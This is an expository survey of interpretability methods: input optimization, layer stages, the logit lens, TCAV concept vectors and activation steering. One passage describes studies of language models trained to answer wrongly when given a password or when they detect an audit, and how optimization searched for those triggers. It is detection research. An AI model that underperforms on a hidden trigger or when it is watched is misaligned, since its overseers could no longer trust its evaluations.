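ADAPT, a method developed by Cardoso and colleagues, relies less on gradients. It first builds prompts by adding tokens the model considers likely, keeping the prompts with the highest activations. It then alternates at random between gradient-guided replacements and replacements the model considers likely in that position. It develops three groups of prompts separately so that small variations on one early success don't take over. It applies a fluency penalty mostly in later rounds, when the penalty is less likely to block the search.

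On 486 dictionary entries, ADAPT reached a higher activation than simple token swapping 70.4% of the time, than EPO 78.6% of the time, and than a search that only appends tokens 84.0% of the time. These rates don't measure how often any of the methods revealed what an entry represents.

Results also depend on which prompts count. EPO beat simple token swapping on 92.4% of entries in *ContextBench*, but on 36.8% in Cardoso and colleagues' test. *ContextBench* excluded prompts that weren't fluent, which removed most of the output from token swapping. Cardoso and colleagues accepted any prompt and gave token swapping six independent attempts at each entry.

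### Reading examples or testing new inputs

Researchers may not need optimized inputs for text as much as for images. A photograph that activates a neuron might show a dog, a fence and some grass. A heatmap can narrow this down to the dog's head, but the head still has a colour, a texture and a shape, and the neuron could be responding to any of them. Researchers can highlight the words in a text on which a neuron is active, and a reader can often see what those words have in common.

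Finding dataset examples also takes less compute than optimization when there are many neurons to study. One pass through a dataset provides examples for thousands of neurons, while optimization has to start again for each one. ADAPT takes about 80 seconds per dictionary entry, so a dictionary of 16,000 entries, the size used in its tests, would take one GPU about 15 days. For a handful of entries, optimization takes less compute than a large search.

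A dataset contains only what people happened to write. Poerner and colleagues point out that if a dataset has few ungrammatical sentences, a neuron may seem to depend on grammar when it only depends on certain words. From the captions, one neuron in their next-word network seemed to be about horse racing, but the optimized input also included motorcycles. In *ContextBench*, the published description of one dictionary entry was misleading. EPO's prompts showed that the entry responds mostly to the number "1". GPT-4o, which relied on the description, failed to activate it strongly.

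Researchers can also write unusual test inputs themselves instead of using optimization. If a neuron is active on French recipes, testing it on an English recipe and a French text about football would help show whether it responds to food or to French. But people can only test the possibilities they think of, and few would have thought of the string "ie example, if".

Optimization can miss unusual inputs too. Graham and colleagues trained language models to answer questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a password, then used EPO to search for prompts that produced wrong answers. EPO found a one-token password in 5.1% of cases. It never found a password of two or three tokens, because getting only part of the password right has no effect. The researchers had much more success with a model that answered wrongly when the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it. There they maximized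 a more direct target, a direction in the model's activations that detects such prompts, and got wrong answers nearly every time. But they needed examples of the trigger to find that direction, so this method wouldn't help someone who didn't know what to look for.

An input that maximizes a feature can also contain things the feature doesn't represent. In the pentagon network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, with directions of length 1, the output for feature 2 is 0.69 when that feature is present alone and 1.31 when its neighbours, features 1 and 3, are also present. The input with the highest activation therefore includes two unrelated features. If the three rarely occur together, dataset examples would mostly show feature 2 without the others, which is a better guide to what the output normally means. The optimized input shows how the network responds to a very rare combination, which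 matters if someone might supply such inputs on purpose.

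## What successive layers do: feature hierarchies and stages of prediction

Images optimized to activate InceptionV1's earliest channels show edges and patches of colour, while those for its late channels show parts of animals and objects. Features in a language model also become more abstract with depth at first, but they become concrete again near the output, because the model has to predict a specific next token.

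### From an edge to a dog's head

The idea that vision builds complex features out of simple ones comes from neuroscience. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, summarise the traditional account, in which neurons in early visual areas respond to edges and bars in a small part of the visual field, deeper ones to basic shapes, and still deeper ones to whole objects. Engineers adopted this arrangement for artificial networks, from the Neocognitron to modern convolutional classifiers.

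InceptionV1 fits the account well. Its first filters detect edges and contrasts between colours. Later layers combine edges into lines, and lines into the curves detected in module 3b. Researchers rebuilt these curve detectors by hand. Neurons after these detect circles, spirals and textures such as fur. Neurons in still later layers detect dogs' heads, first those facing one way and finally those facing either way. The evidence is best for the earliest features, and the step from curves and fur to the first head detectors is the least well documented.

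### What the convolutional design contributes

A neuron in a convolutional network can only depend on the pixels inside its receptive field, which grows from layer to layer:

new width = old width + (filter width − 1) × spacing

Here the spacing is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions on the layer's input grid. The output of module 3a has a receptive field of up to 59 pixels and a spacing of 8, so a filter 5 positions wide in module 3b extends the field to 59 + 4 × 8 = 91 pixels. The same calculation for other parts of InceptionV1 gives:

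| Output of | Widest receptive field | Examples of features |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 7 pixels | Edges, colour contrasts |
| Module 3a | 59 pixels | Lines, short curves |
| Module 3b | 91 pixels | Curves with a radius of about 60 pixels |
| Module 4a | 171 pixels | Fur |
| Module 4c | 299 pixels, more than the whole image | Cars |

A first-layer neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image, so no amount of training could make it detect a dog's head unless the head is tiny. The patch is larger for neurons in later layers, and pooling speeds up this growth by doubling the distance in pixels between neighboring positions. A filter 5 positions wide therefore adds 32 pixels to the patch's width in module 3b but 64 in module 4a. Pooling also discards the exact position of a curve or an eye, which helps a later neuron detect heads because the parts of a head are never in exactly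 the same arrangement.

In InceptionV1, each module also receives only the output of the module before it, with no running sum that carries earlier results forward. If module 4a depends on an edge that the first layer detected, every module in between has to use some of its channels to pass that edge along. In a transformer, the residual stream is such a sum, so the edge stays there unless a later layer removes it.

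### From tokens to ideas and back

Elhage and colleagues looked through neurons in SoLU language models with 16 to 64 layers and found different kinds at different depths. People found the neurons in these models easier to interpret.

Many early neurons undo the effects of cutting text into tokens. One is active on "ing" when it completes "Trending", which the model receives as "Trend" and "ing". Three others respond to "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none responds to it in English. Neurons in the middle layers represent more abstract things. One is active on numbers, written as digits or words, but only when they count people. Late neurons turn words back into tokens. One is active on "st" and makes "rag" more likely next, which helps the model write "stragglers" as three tokens.

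Elhage and colleagues called this layout very preliminary. They picked their examples informally and didn't count how many neurons in each layer fit the pattern. They had also failed to find most of these neurons in ordinary models, so the survey may describe SoLU models better than others. The claim about early layers has some independent support, since Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the early layers of ordinary models that help identify phrases such as "social security".

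### Removing layers and changing their order

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied layers by removing them one at a time from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, so that the residual stream passed unchanged to the next layer. In a separate test, they swapped two neighbouring layers. They didn't retrain the models after either change.

When one layer was removed or two were swapped, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. That range can't cover the first layer, because removing or moving it was catastrophic in all the models and left them spreading their predictions over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though the GPT-2 models mostly made the same predictions as before. In the middle of the network, neither change did much harm, and swapping two layers did less harm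 than removing one. Scores on three standard tests followed a similar pattern.

Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements, some of them on three further model families, and proposed four stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join tokens into words and names | Attention goes mainly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features that depend on context | A simple classifier can best tell what a word means from middle layers |
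| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common after the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Rule out unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens dominate the last few layers |

One early attention head in Pythia 2.8B carries information from the first pieces of a long word, such as "refurbishments", to its last piece. One experiment tested the sharpening stage by repeating each layer within blocks of five layers. Repeating layers in the second half of a model made its predictions more confident, and repeating those at 80–90% of the depth also improved its test scores.

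The evidence for feature engineering is weaker. The classifier had to decide whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Its accuracy peaked in the middle layers but stayed below about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Layers can look interchangeable in one test and incompatible in another. *No Free Swap* (2026) compares four such tests: putting one layer in another's place, exchanging two layers, removing a layer, and averaging two layers' weights. The results from GPT-2 and Pythia therefore show that the exact order of the middle layers matters little, but not that neighbouring layers do the same job. Researchers also use the term "layer swap" for different tests. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025), it means replacing one layer's activations with another's, while Lad and colleagues changed the order in which the layers run.

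### Reading a prediction before the last layer

Much of the evidence for the prediction stage comes from the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It shows what a model would predict if it stopped after a given layer. Researchers take the residual stream x at layer ℓ and apply the model's own output step:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(x_ℓ))

W_U is the matrix that produces the token scores, and "norm" is the rescaling the model normally applies before it. The method gives the same result as removing every later layer. It works because the stream has the same width throughout the model.

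Lad and colleagues measured the uncertainty of each reading by its entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each token. Entropy is 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely and all others are impossible, and 15.6 bits when all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are equally likely. It stayed high through the first half of the models and then fell steadily. The readings also moved closer to the final prediction from about the middle onward.

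An earlier layer can give a high-entropy reading even when it contains the information needed for a confident prediction, if that information lies in directions that the output matrix doesn't use. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes the tuned lens, which corrects for this by training a small translation step for each layer and applying it before the output matrix.

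The logit lens also works on a vision transformer. The model normally computes its label scores from the class token alone, but researchers can apply the same output step to each patch. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, this method labelled the patches showing the cat as a cat and those showing the toilet as a toilet. The labels roughly outlined both objects, though nobody had trained the model to separate objects. The method also made mistakes, such as labelling the middle of a green apple as a bagel.

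Across successive layers, the lens's prediction changed late, from a dog just before block 9 to a cat just before block 10. ImageNet has over a hundred labels for dog breeds and only a handful for domestic cats, so even a vague representation of a furry animal is likely to come out as a dog. This change, observed in a single photograph, therefore isn't enough to conclude that the model recognises an animal first and works out the species afterwards.

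Researchers can't apply the lens directly to InceptionV1. Module 3a produces 256 channels, while the output matrix needs 1,024. Even if the sizes matched, there would be no reason to expect channels with the same index in different modules to represent the same thing. Researchers would have to train a new classifier for each layer, which would measure what information the layer contains rather than what the network's own output step would predict from it.

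### Image networks that survive losing a layer

The tolerance that Lad and colleagues found isn't specific to language. Eight years earlier, Veit and colleagues had removed layers from two kinds of convolutional network trained to sort small photographs into ten categories. One was a version of VGG, in which each layer depends only on the layer before it. The other was a ResNet, which keeps a running sum much as a transformer does:

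yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)

where fᵢ is the computation in block i. Removing any layer from VGG reduced its accuracy to chance. Removing a block from the ResNet usually made no noticeable difference.

Veit and colleagues explain this by counting paths. Information can go through each block or around it, so a network with three blocks has 2³ = 8 paths from input to output. Removing one block leaves four of them intact, whereas removing a layer from VGG breaks its only path. The ResNet's paths aren't fully separate, since each block applies a nonlinear function to the whole sum it receives, but the explanation correctly predicts that damage builds up gradually. With 10 of the ResNet's 54 blocks removed, only one path in 1,024 remained, yet the network still classified about 80% of the pictures correctly.

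Vision transformers behave similarly. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) found that removing any single block except the first did not reduce accuracy much.

| Network | Input | Running sum | Effect of removing one layer or block |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | Images | No | Accuracy falls to chance |
| ResNet | Images | Yes | Usually unnoticeable, larger where the grid shrinks |
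| Vision transformers | Images | Yes | Small, except for the first block |
| GPT-2 and Pythia | Text | Yes | Small in the middle, catastrophic for the first layer |

The running sum is the likely explanation, since networks that have one tolerate the loss whether they process images or text. Model size and the amount of training data also matter. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that larger vision transformers coped better with losing several blocks, while those trained on more images coped worse, perhaps because they used more of their capacity.

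They also found that removing MLP layers from a vision transformer did less harm than removing the same number of attention layers, while the opposite seemed to be true of language models. The difference could be due to the images, the classification objective or the fact that each patch in a vision transformer can attend to every other patch.

*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) describes a less drastic test, in which researchers dropped some of the activations inside a network. A large vision transformer tolerated losing up to 25% of them, while losses in the early layers of a ResNet-50 clearly reduced its accuracy. The researchers warned against comparing the figures directly because the two designs are so different.

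### Whether text causes the return to tokens

An image classifier outputs a label such as "collie", which is about as abstract as anything it computes, so it never has to turn abstract features back into something concrete. A language model outputs tokens, the same kind of thing it takes as input. The difference between the two kinds of model could therefore come from the training objective, which can be checked by studying models that predict an image piece by piece.

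*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) measured how useful each layer's activations were for 32 text tasks, such as classifying passages or grouping similar ones. The best layer was often near the middle and beat the last layer by 2 to 16 percentage points on average. This was true of ordinary language models, of BERT, which fills in missing words, and of Mamba, a language model with no attention layers.

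They also measured how many directions the activations vary along. If pᵢ is the share of the total variation along direction i, the entropy is

S = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and e^S gives a rough count of the directions in use. Variation spread evenly over eight directions gives a count of 8, while variation along a single direction gives 1. In models that predict the next token, this entropy fell sharply in the middle layers. The change was milder in BERT, even though BERT also processes text.

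Among image transformers, only those trained to predict the patches of an image in order, such as AIM, had the same bottleneck in the middle. Models with other objectives generally kept improving until the last layer. Skean and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than the type of data. That fits the idea that the last layers of a language model specialise in producing tokens. But *Layer by Layer* doesn't test this directly, since other things can also make a layer less useful for classifying passages. Some more specific evidence comes from multilingual models. According to the review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), one study found that activations for different languages became more alike until about three-quarters of the way through the model and then less alike, as we'd expect if the last layers deal with the words of a particular language.

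Objectives other than predicting the next piece can also leave the best features in the middle layers. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes an image model from Meta, trained to match images and videos with text, whose best general-purpose features were in intermediate layers. This suggests a broader explanation: the last layers of any network specialise in whatever its training rewards. A classifier would then be a special case, because people usually test it on the same kind of labels it learned from.

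A useful comparison would be a transformer trained only to classify passages of text, which would read tokens but never have to produce any. If its features stayed abstract up to the last layer, text alone couldn't explain why the late layers of language models return to features for specific tokens.

### Features and computation

A feature hierarchy describes which features occur at each depth and which earlier ones the network builds them from, while stages describe what each group of layers contributes to the output. A network can have both. The features that Kim and colleagues traced for a Granny Smith apple form a hierarchy inside a vision transformer, but vision transformers also go through something like stages. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that the class token changed slowly in the early layers and rapidly in the later ones, where the patches changed little. Blocking attention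 between patches did serious damage in the first blocks but little in the last ones. The early layers therefore seem to combine information from across the image, and the late layers seem to collect it for the label.

Early layers in both kinds of transformer also work more locally than their design requires. In language models, early layers attend mostly to nearby tokens. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues let image patches attend only to their neighbours, accuracy usually fell less than when they blocked the same number of connections at random. Transformers seem to learn from both photographs and text to start with small regions, though less strictly than convolutional networks, which are built to do so.

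A network can build features step by step and still work with a step missing. This may be because several layers each add part of a feature to the running sum, so losing one only weakens it. The hierarchy may also have fewer steps than the network has layers. In Veit and colleagues' 110-layer ResNet, most of the training signal came through paths only 10 to 34 layers long. Shuffling its blocks, which puts some late computations before early ones, also raised the error gradually instead of breaking the network at once.

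Average accuracy can also hide failures. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku first identifies Texas and then Austin, so the layers that represent Texas have to come before those that use it. Removing one of these layers could ruin that answer with almost no effect on average accuracy, because few tokens in ordinary text depend on such a chain. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that their stages describe overall trends and that individual tokens may follow different paths. Repeating the removals on prompts that need two steps, and on photographs where one feature clearly depends on another, would show how much of the apparent tolerance to losing layers comes from easy predictions.

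## Concept vectors: from testing image classifiers to steering language models

Researchers can also start from a concept, such as stripes or honesty, and look for a direction in a layer's activations that represents it. In image classifiers, they have mostly used such directions to test whether a concept affects a label. In language models, they mostly add the direction to the activations while the model runs, to change what it writes.

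### Testing whether stripes matter for "zebra"

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs) and a method called Testing with CAVs, or TCAV. Suppose we want to know whether stripes matter when InceptionV1 labels a photograph "zebra". "Striped" isn't one of the network's labels, but researchers can define it with examples:

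1. They collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. They run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. They train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the concept vector v is the direction perpendicular to that surface, pointing to the striped side.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, they calculate how fast the zebra score changes as the activations move along v.
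5. They report the share of zebra photographs for which the change is positive. This is the TCAV score.
6. They repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5.

If a is the list of activations and h(a) the zebra score, the quantity in step 4 is

S = lim (ε→0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

In a layer with only two activations, a gradient of (3, −1) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8) give S = 1.8 − 0.8 = 1. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of S, so it could still be 0.8 if stripes barely affected the classifier's output for any of the photographs.

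The repetition is necessary because any set of pictures produces a vector, even a meaningless one. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues made some of their vectors from only 30 pictures per concept, and the last module of InceptionV1 has 50,176 activations (7 × 7 positions with 1,024 channels each), so a linear classifier can almost always separate two arbitrary sets perfectly. In module 4a, a vector for dots got a high score for zebras but failed the significance test. Stripes were the most important concept in the results that passed. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a related check, in which researchers compare the concept's score with the score from random images.

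A vector can pass the test without representing stripes. All 500 runs use the same striped pictures and vary only the random ones, so they can't show whether the striped pictures share some other feature. With that many runs, a score only slightly above 0.5 can also be statistically significant.

The group checked TCAV on four networks for which they had a good idea of the right answer. They trained the networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions then showed how much it had relied on the picture rather than the caption. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture both rose as the captions became less reliable. But many pairs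 of concepts are harder to tell apart than an object and a written word.

### Layers, overlapping concepts and the choice of examples

Each TCAV score is for one concept at one layer. In InceptionV1, stripes influenced the zebra score in earlier layers, while a concept for race influenced the ping-pong ball score more strongly near the output. Linear classifiers could recognise colours from the activations at any layer but recognised objects better in later ones. So a concept with a low score at one layer may still influence the network's prediction at another.

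Concepts also overlap. When the group used a vector for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, pictures of pinstripes ranked first, presumably because the CEOs in the examples wore suits. To distinguish related concepts, the researchers sometimes trained the classifier on one concept against others, such as stripes against dots and mesh, rather than against random pictures. Many of their results use these relative vectors. These results can show that stripes matter more than dots for "zebra", but not how much stripes matter on their own.

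*Explaining Explainability* (2024) found that a vector may also depend on where the concept is in the example pictures. If the stripes are always on the left, the vector may represent stripes on the left rather than stripes in general. This can happen because TCAV gives each channel a separate weight at every position, undoing the weight sharing of a convolutional network. Averaging each channel over all positions first would prevent this, but would also lose any concept that depends on the arrangement of the picture. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* describes attacks on these methods that make an irrelevant concept look important.

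### Adding a vector to a language model

The formula for S measures what happens to the score after a tiny step along the concept vector. To steer a language model, researchers take a large step in the same sense and let the model continue from there. The most common recipe doesn't need a classifier. They run the model on texts with and without the concept, average the activations at one layer over each set, and subtract:

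v = μ₁ − μ₀

h′ = h + αv

Here μ₁ is the average with the concept, μ₀ the average without it, and h the residual stream while the model generates text. A larger α has a stronger effect, and a negative α pushes the model away from the concept.

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used the simplest version, which needs only one pair of prompts and which they call activation addition. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplied the result by a chosen strength and added it to the residual stream. Given the opening "I hate you because", the steered model continued with a declaration of love instead of an insult. A vector for weddings worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2 XL, where more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

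Steering also made the text less fluent. When the researchers tried to make the language model OPT continue positive film reviews negatively, activation addition raised the success rate from 17.5% to 43.2%, but disfluency, a measure of how improbable the text is according to another language model, rose from 9 to 24. These percentages are better evidence of the method's reliability than the most striking examples, which overstate it. The researchers tried various pairs of prompts before finding ones that worked, then showed the best of three completions.

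Two prompts such as "Love" and "Hate" may differ in ways unrelated to the concept. Averaging over many pairs reduces the influence of such differences. Contrastive activation addition (Rimsky et al., 2024) uses the mean difference across many pairs.

### Where the idea came from

Activation addition doesn't seem to have come from TCAV, since Turner and colleagues don't cite the TCAV paper. They credit two older kinds of vector arithmetic. One is word2vec, a 2013 method that represents each word as a list of numbers, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" ends up near "queen". The other comes from image generators. By 2016, researchers had found that moving a generator's internal values in a particular direction makes a face smile. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues also cite word vectors and work on image generators, so TCAV and activation addition have common origins.

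*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), by Li, Patel and colleagues, is closer to TCAV. They trained linear classifiers on the outputs of individual attention heads to find the heads that best distinguish true from false statements, then shifted those heads' activations towards the truthful side by a multiple of their standard deviation. They considered shifting perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, as in TCAV, or along the line between the average activations for true and false statements. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg co-wrote both this paper and the TCAV paper.

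Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, cite TCAV among earlier work that found concepts as directions. They named the field representation engineering and divided it into reading a concept from a model's activations and controlling the model with it. To find a direction for a behaviour such as honesty, they run the model with two contrasting instructions, take the difference between each pair of activations, and flip the sign of every other difference. They then find the direction along which the resulting vectors vary most. If most of the pairs differ in the same way, this direction is close to the mean of the differences before flipping.

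Reading worked well for truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the most probable answer was right 32% of the time, averaged over three sizes of Llama 2 Chat. The answer that scored highest along a truthfulness direction was right 57–61% of the time, depending on the examples used to find the direction. But the group warned that a direction good for reading may not be good for control. They got better control by running each new input with two contrasting prompts and using the difference between the runs, which takes more computation.

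### Vectors for character traits

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated version of the mean difference for traits such as evil, sycophancy and making things up. Given a trait and a short description of it, a program writes prompts that produce opposite behaviours and compares the activations during the two kinds of response. *Steering at the Source* (2026) gives an example in which one prompt describes the model as an evil assistant that should show malice, and its counterpart describes it as a helpful assistant that should be ethical. Since these prompts differ in helpfulness as well as evil, the resulting vector could represent some of both, just as the vector for "CEO" picked up pinstripes.

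Anthropic used the vectors on two open models with seven and eight billion weights. The activation of the evil vector before the model answered predicted whether the answer would be evil. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on data that made them worse, such as wrong answers to maths questions. Subtracting a trait's vector after fine-tuning reduced the trait but also lowered scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge.

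They had more success adding the unwanted vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training needs to change the weights less to produce it. The method limited the change in character with little or no loss on MMLU. As a knowledge test, MMLU can miss other kinds of damage, so *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) also measures whether the model complies with harmful requests at each steering strength.

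*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tests ready-made vectors for reducing sycophancy, each the difference between a model playing a role and the same model as its default assistant. These vectors rivalled one made specifically for that purpose. As a control, the researchers tried ten random directions at the same strength, much as researchers compare a TCAV score with scores from random pictures. If vectors made for other purposes can reduce sycophancy, doing so isn't enough to show that a vector represents it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default assistant to a single direction and reports that models can drift away from the assistant end during some conversations.

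### Why a good detector may steer badly

The mean difference isn't always the direction that best separates activations with and without a feature, although *Selective Steering* (2026) describes it that way. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and both rise with a photograph's contrast. Each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, both among striped photographs and among the others. Stripes raise only the first activation, so the averages are (2, 1) with stripes and (1, 1) without, and the mean difference is (1, 0).

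A high first activation could mean that a picture has stripes or just that it has high contrast. The second activation depends on contrast but not on stripes, so subtracting some of it makes stripes easier to detect. The best direction for this, called the Fisher discriminant, is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where Σ is the covariance matrix within each group. In this example,

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

Σ⁻¹(1, 0) = (1, −0.8) / 0.36

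The length of w doesn't matter, so the best direction is (1, −0.8). The cosine of its angle with the mean difference is 1/√1.64, or 0.78, so the two are 39 degrees apart. If the activations follow a normal distribution, a cutoff halfway between the averages gives these results:

| Direction | Difference between the averages | Standard deviation within each group | Pictures classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
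| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 69% |
| Best detector, (1, −0.8) | 1 | 0.6 | 80% |

The mean difference is better for steering. Adding (1, 0) to the average picture without stripes changes its activations from (1, 1) to (2, 1), the average for pictures with stripes. Adding (1, −0.8) changes them to (2, 0.2), so later layers receive the signal for stripes and a false signal for low contrast. Few real pictures have this combination. Among striped pictures with a first activation of 2, the second activation averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so 0.2 is 1.3 standard deviations below average.

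Using the detector can also reverse a TCAV result. Suppose the zebra score is x₁ + 2x₂. Adding the mean difference, (1, 0), raises the score by 1, but adding the detector's vector, (1, −0.8), lowers it by 0.6. The TCAV score would therefore be 1 with the mean difference and 0 with the detector, even though adding stripes raises the zebra score.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) made this argument for image classifiers. They put timestamps on some pictures of melanoma, a skin cancer, so that networks would learn to treat a timestamp as a sign of the disease. They defined the true direction for each picture as the change in activations when they added the timestamp. The mean difference matched this better than a classifier's direction did at every layer of VGG16, though the classifier was better at telling which pictures had timestamps. The better match is unsurprising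 because the mean difference estimates nearly the same quantity as their true direction.

Their retraining experiments are a more independent test. They fine-tuned the networks with a penalty on S², the square of the change that TCAV measures, so that the cancer score would stop depending on the timestamp. Before fine-tuning, the timestamp accounted for 62% of the pixels' measured influence on VGG16's output. This share fell to 54–60% with vectors from four kinds of linear classifier and to 26% with the mean difference. In two other networks, no vector changed the share much. In one of these, ResNet18, the mean difference still raised accuracy on pictures that all had timestamps from 54% to 73%, but accuracy on clean pictures fell from 84% to 76%.

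### The same problem in language models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), researchers found that, of the directions they tried, the mean difference had the most effect on a language model's output. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between the detector and the mean difference:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

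When λ is zero, this is the Fisher discriminant. As λ grows, it approaches the mean difference. In the stripes example, λ = 1 gives (1, −0.4), which is 22 degrees from the mean difference. A real model has thousands of activations per layer. The researchers had fewer examples than activations, so Σ had no inverse and λ had to be above zero.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B on truthfulness and sentiment. To compare the vectors fairly, they adjusted the strength of each one so that it changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. The best detectors gave a random text with the concept a higher score than a random text without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mean difference. But the best detector had only 21–64% of the mean difference's effect when used to steer the models towards true answers.

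The result for sentiment was less clear. The best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27–56% better. Most of that advantage came from measuring detection and steering on different kinds of text. When Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts, the advantage disappeared in two of the models and shrank in the third. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best detector was. The pattern held in 59 of 60 cases when they varied the layer.

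The mean difference includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples, so if the striped pictures also contain more grass, it points partly towards grass. A model also may not use a direction at all. In the example, adding (1, 0) would not change the output if later layers ignored the first activation. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that are present in a language model's activations but hard to steer with the mean difference, because that direction doesn't line up with the matrix that produces the token scores.

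Researchers still steer with both kinds of vector. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) compares them, computing each from 50 texts with a concept and 50 without. For some data, the choice of vector greatly affects how separable the examples look. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates a case in which the two sets of examples overlap heavily along the mean difference, though a linear classifier can separate them fairly well.

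### How well steering works

The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) compared several ways to make a language model include a chosen concept in its answers. These include asking for the concept in the prompt, adding a vector made from labelled examples, and strengthening an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, which is learned without labels. A language model writes the labelled examples by answering some instructions normally and working the concept into its answers to others. Simple baselines, including prompting, outperformed the sparse autoencoders.

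Dictionary entries may still be good directions for steering, because part of this poor result came from choosing the wrong ones. Researchers compute a mean difference from examples of the concept they want, but they have to find a suitable dictionary entry among thousands, and its label may be wrong. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to choose and describe the entries, and their entries came close to the benchmark's reference result from LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning. But this method needs labelled examples, and one attraction of sparse autoencoders was avoiding the need for them.

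Some outputs are also harder to change than others. Sadeghi and Becker made a vector for questions a model couldn't answer and used it to make three models say that they didn't know. They asked each question several times. Steering raised the rate of "I don't know" by 18–44 percentage points when a model kept changing its answer and was never right, but by only 2–5 points when it kept repeating the same wrong answer. Random directions with the same side effect raised the rate by 1–9 points on the questions with changing answers, so most of the effect there came from the vector rather than from disturbing the model.

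### Why researchers steer generators but rarely classifiers

If researchers added a stripes vector while a classifier processed a photograph of a horse, the label might change to "zebra". This would confirm that stripes matter, but researchers can get similar information from the gradient with TCAV, and the wrong label would have no practical use. A language model, however, usually has many acceptable outputs. People may want the same answer in a warmer tone or with less flattery, and adding a vector can make that change without retraining the model.

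Generating text also gives the vector more chances to have an effect. A classifier runs once and produces one set of scores, whereas a language model runs again for each new token, and researchers can add the vector every time. Each word the model writes also becomes part of its next input, so once it has written "wedding", other words about weddings become more likely even without the vector.

The residual stream makes steering convenient because every later layer reads from the sum that the vector changes. ResNets and vision transformers also have a running sum, but researchers seldom steer them when they are classifiers. Image generators are further evidence that architecture and text aren't the main reasons steering is more common in language models than in image classifiers. Researchers added smile vectors to image generators years before activation addition, and Pahde and colleagues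 mention similar edits to faces in newer generators.

In classifiers, researchers more often try to remove the influence of a concept, such as timestamps on medical images, graffiti on freight cars or words written over photographs. Persona vectors have a similar use in language models. Pahde and colleagues penalised a network during training for relying on a timestamp, while Anthropic added the vector for an unwanted trait during training so that the model wouldn't have to learn the trait.

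## Tests that explanations failed in both fields

Researchers compare TCAV scores with scores from random pictures, and steering vectors with random directions, because a result that random pictures or directions can also produce is poor evidence of a concept. Several other kinds of explanation looked convincing at first but failed similar controls.

### Saliency maps and random weights

A saliency map marks the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which measures how much the label's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. By 2018 researchers had proposed many refinements, often guided by how good the maps looked.

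In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1, with random ones in 17 steps, from the output back to the input. After the last step, none of the trained weights remained, so a map that explained the network's decisions should have changed completely.

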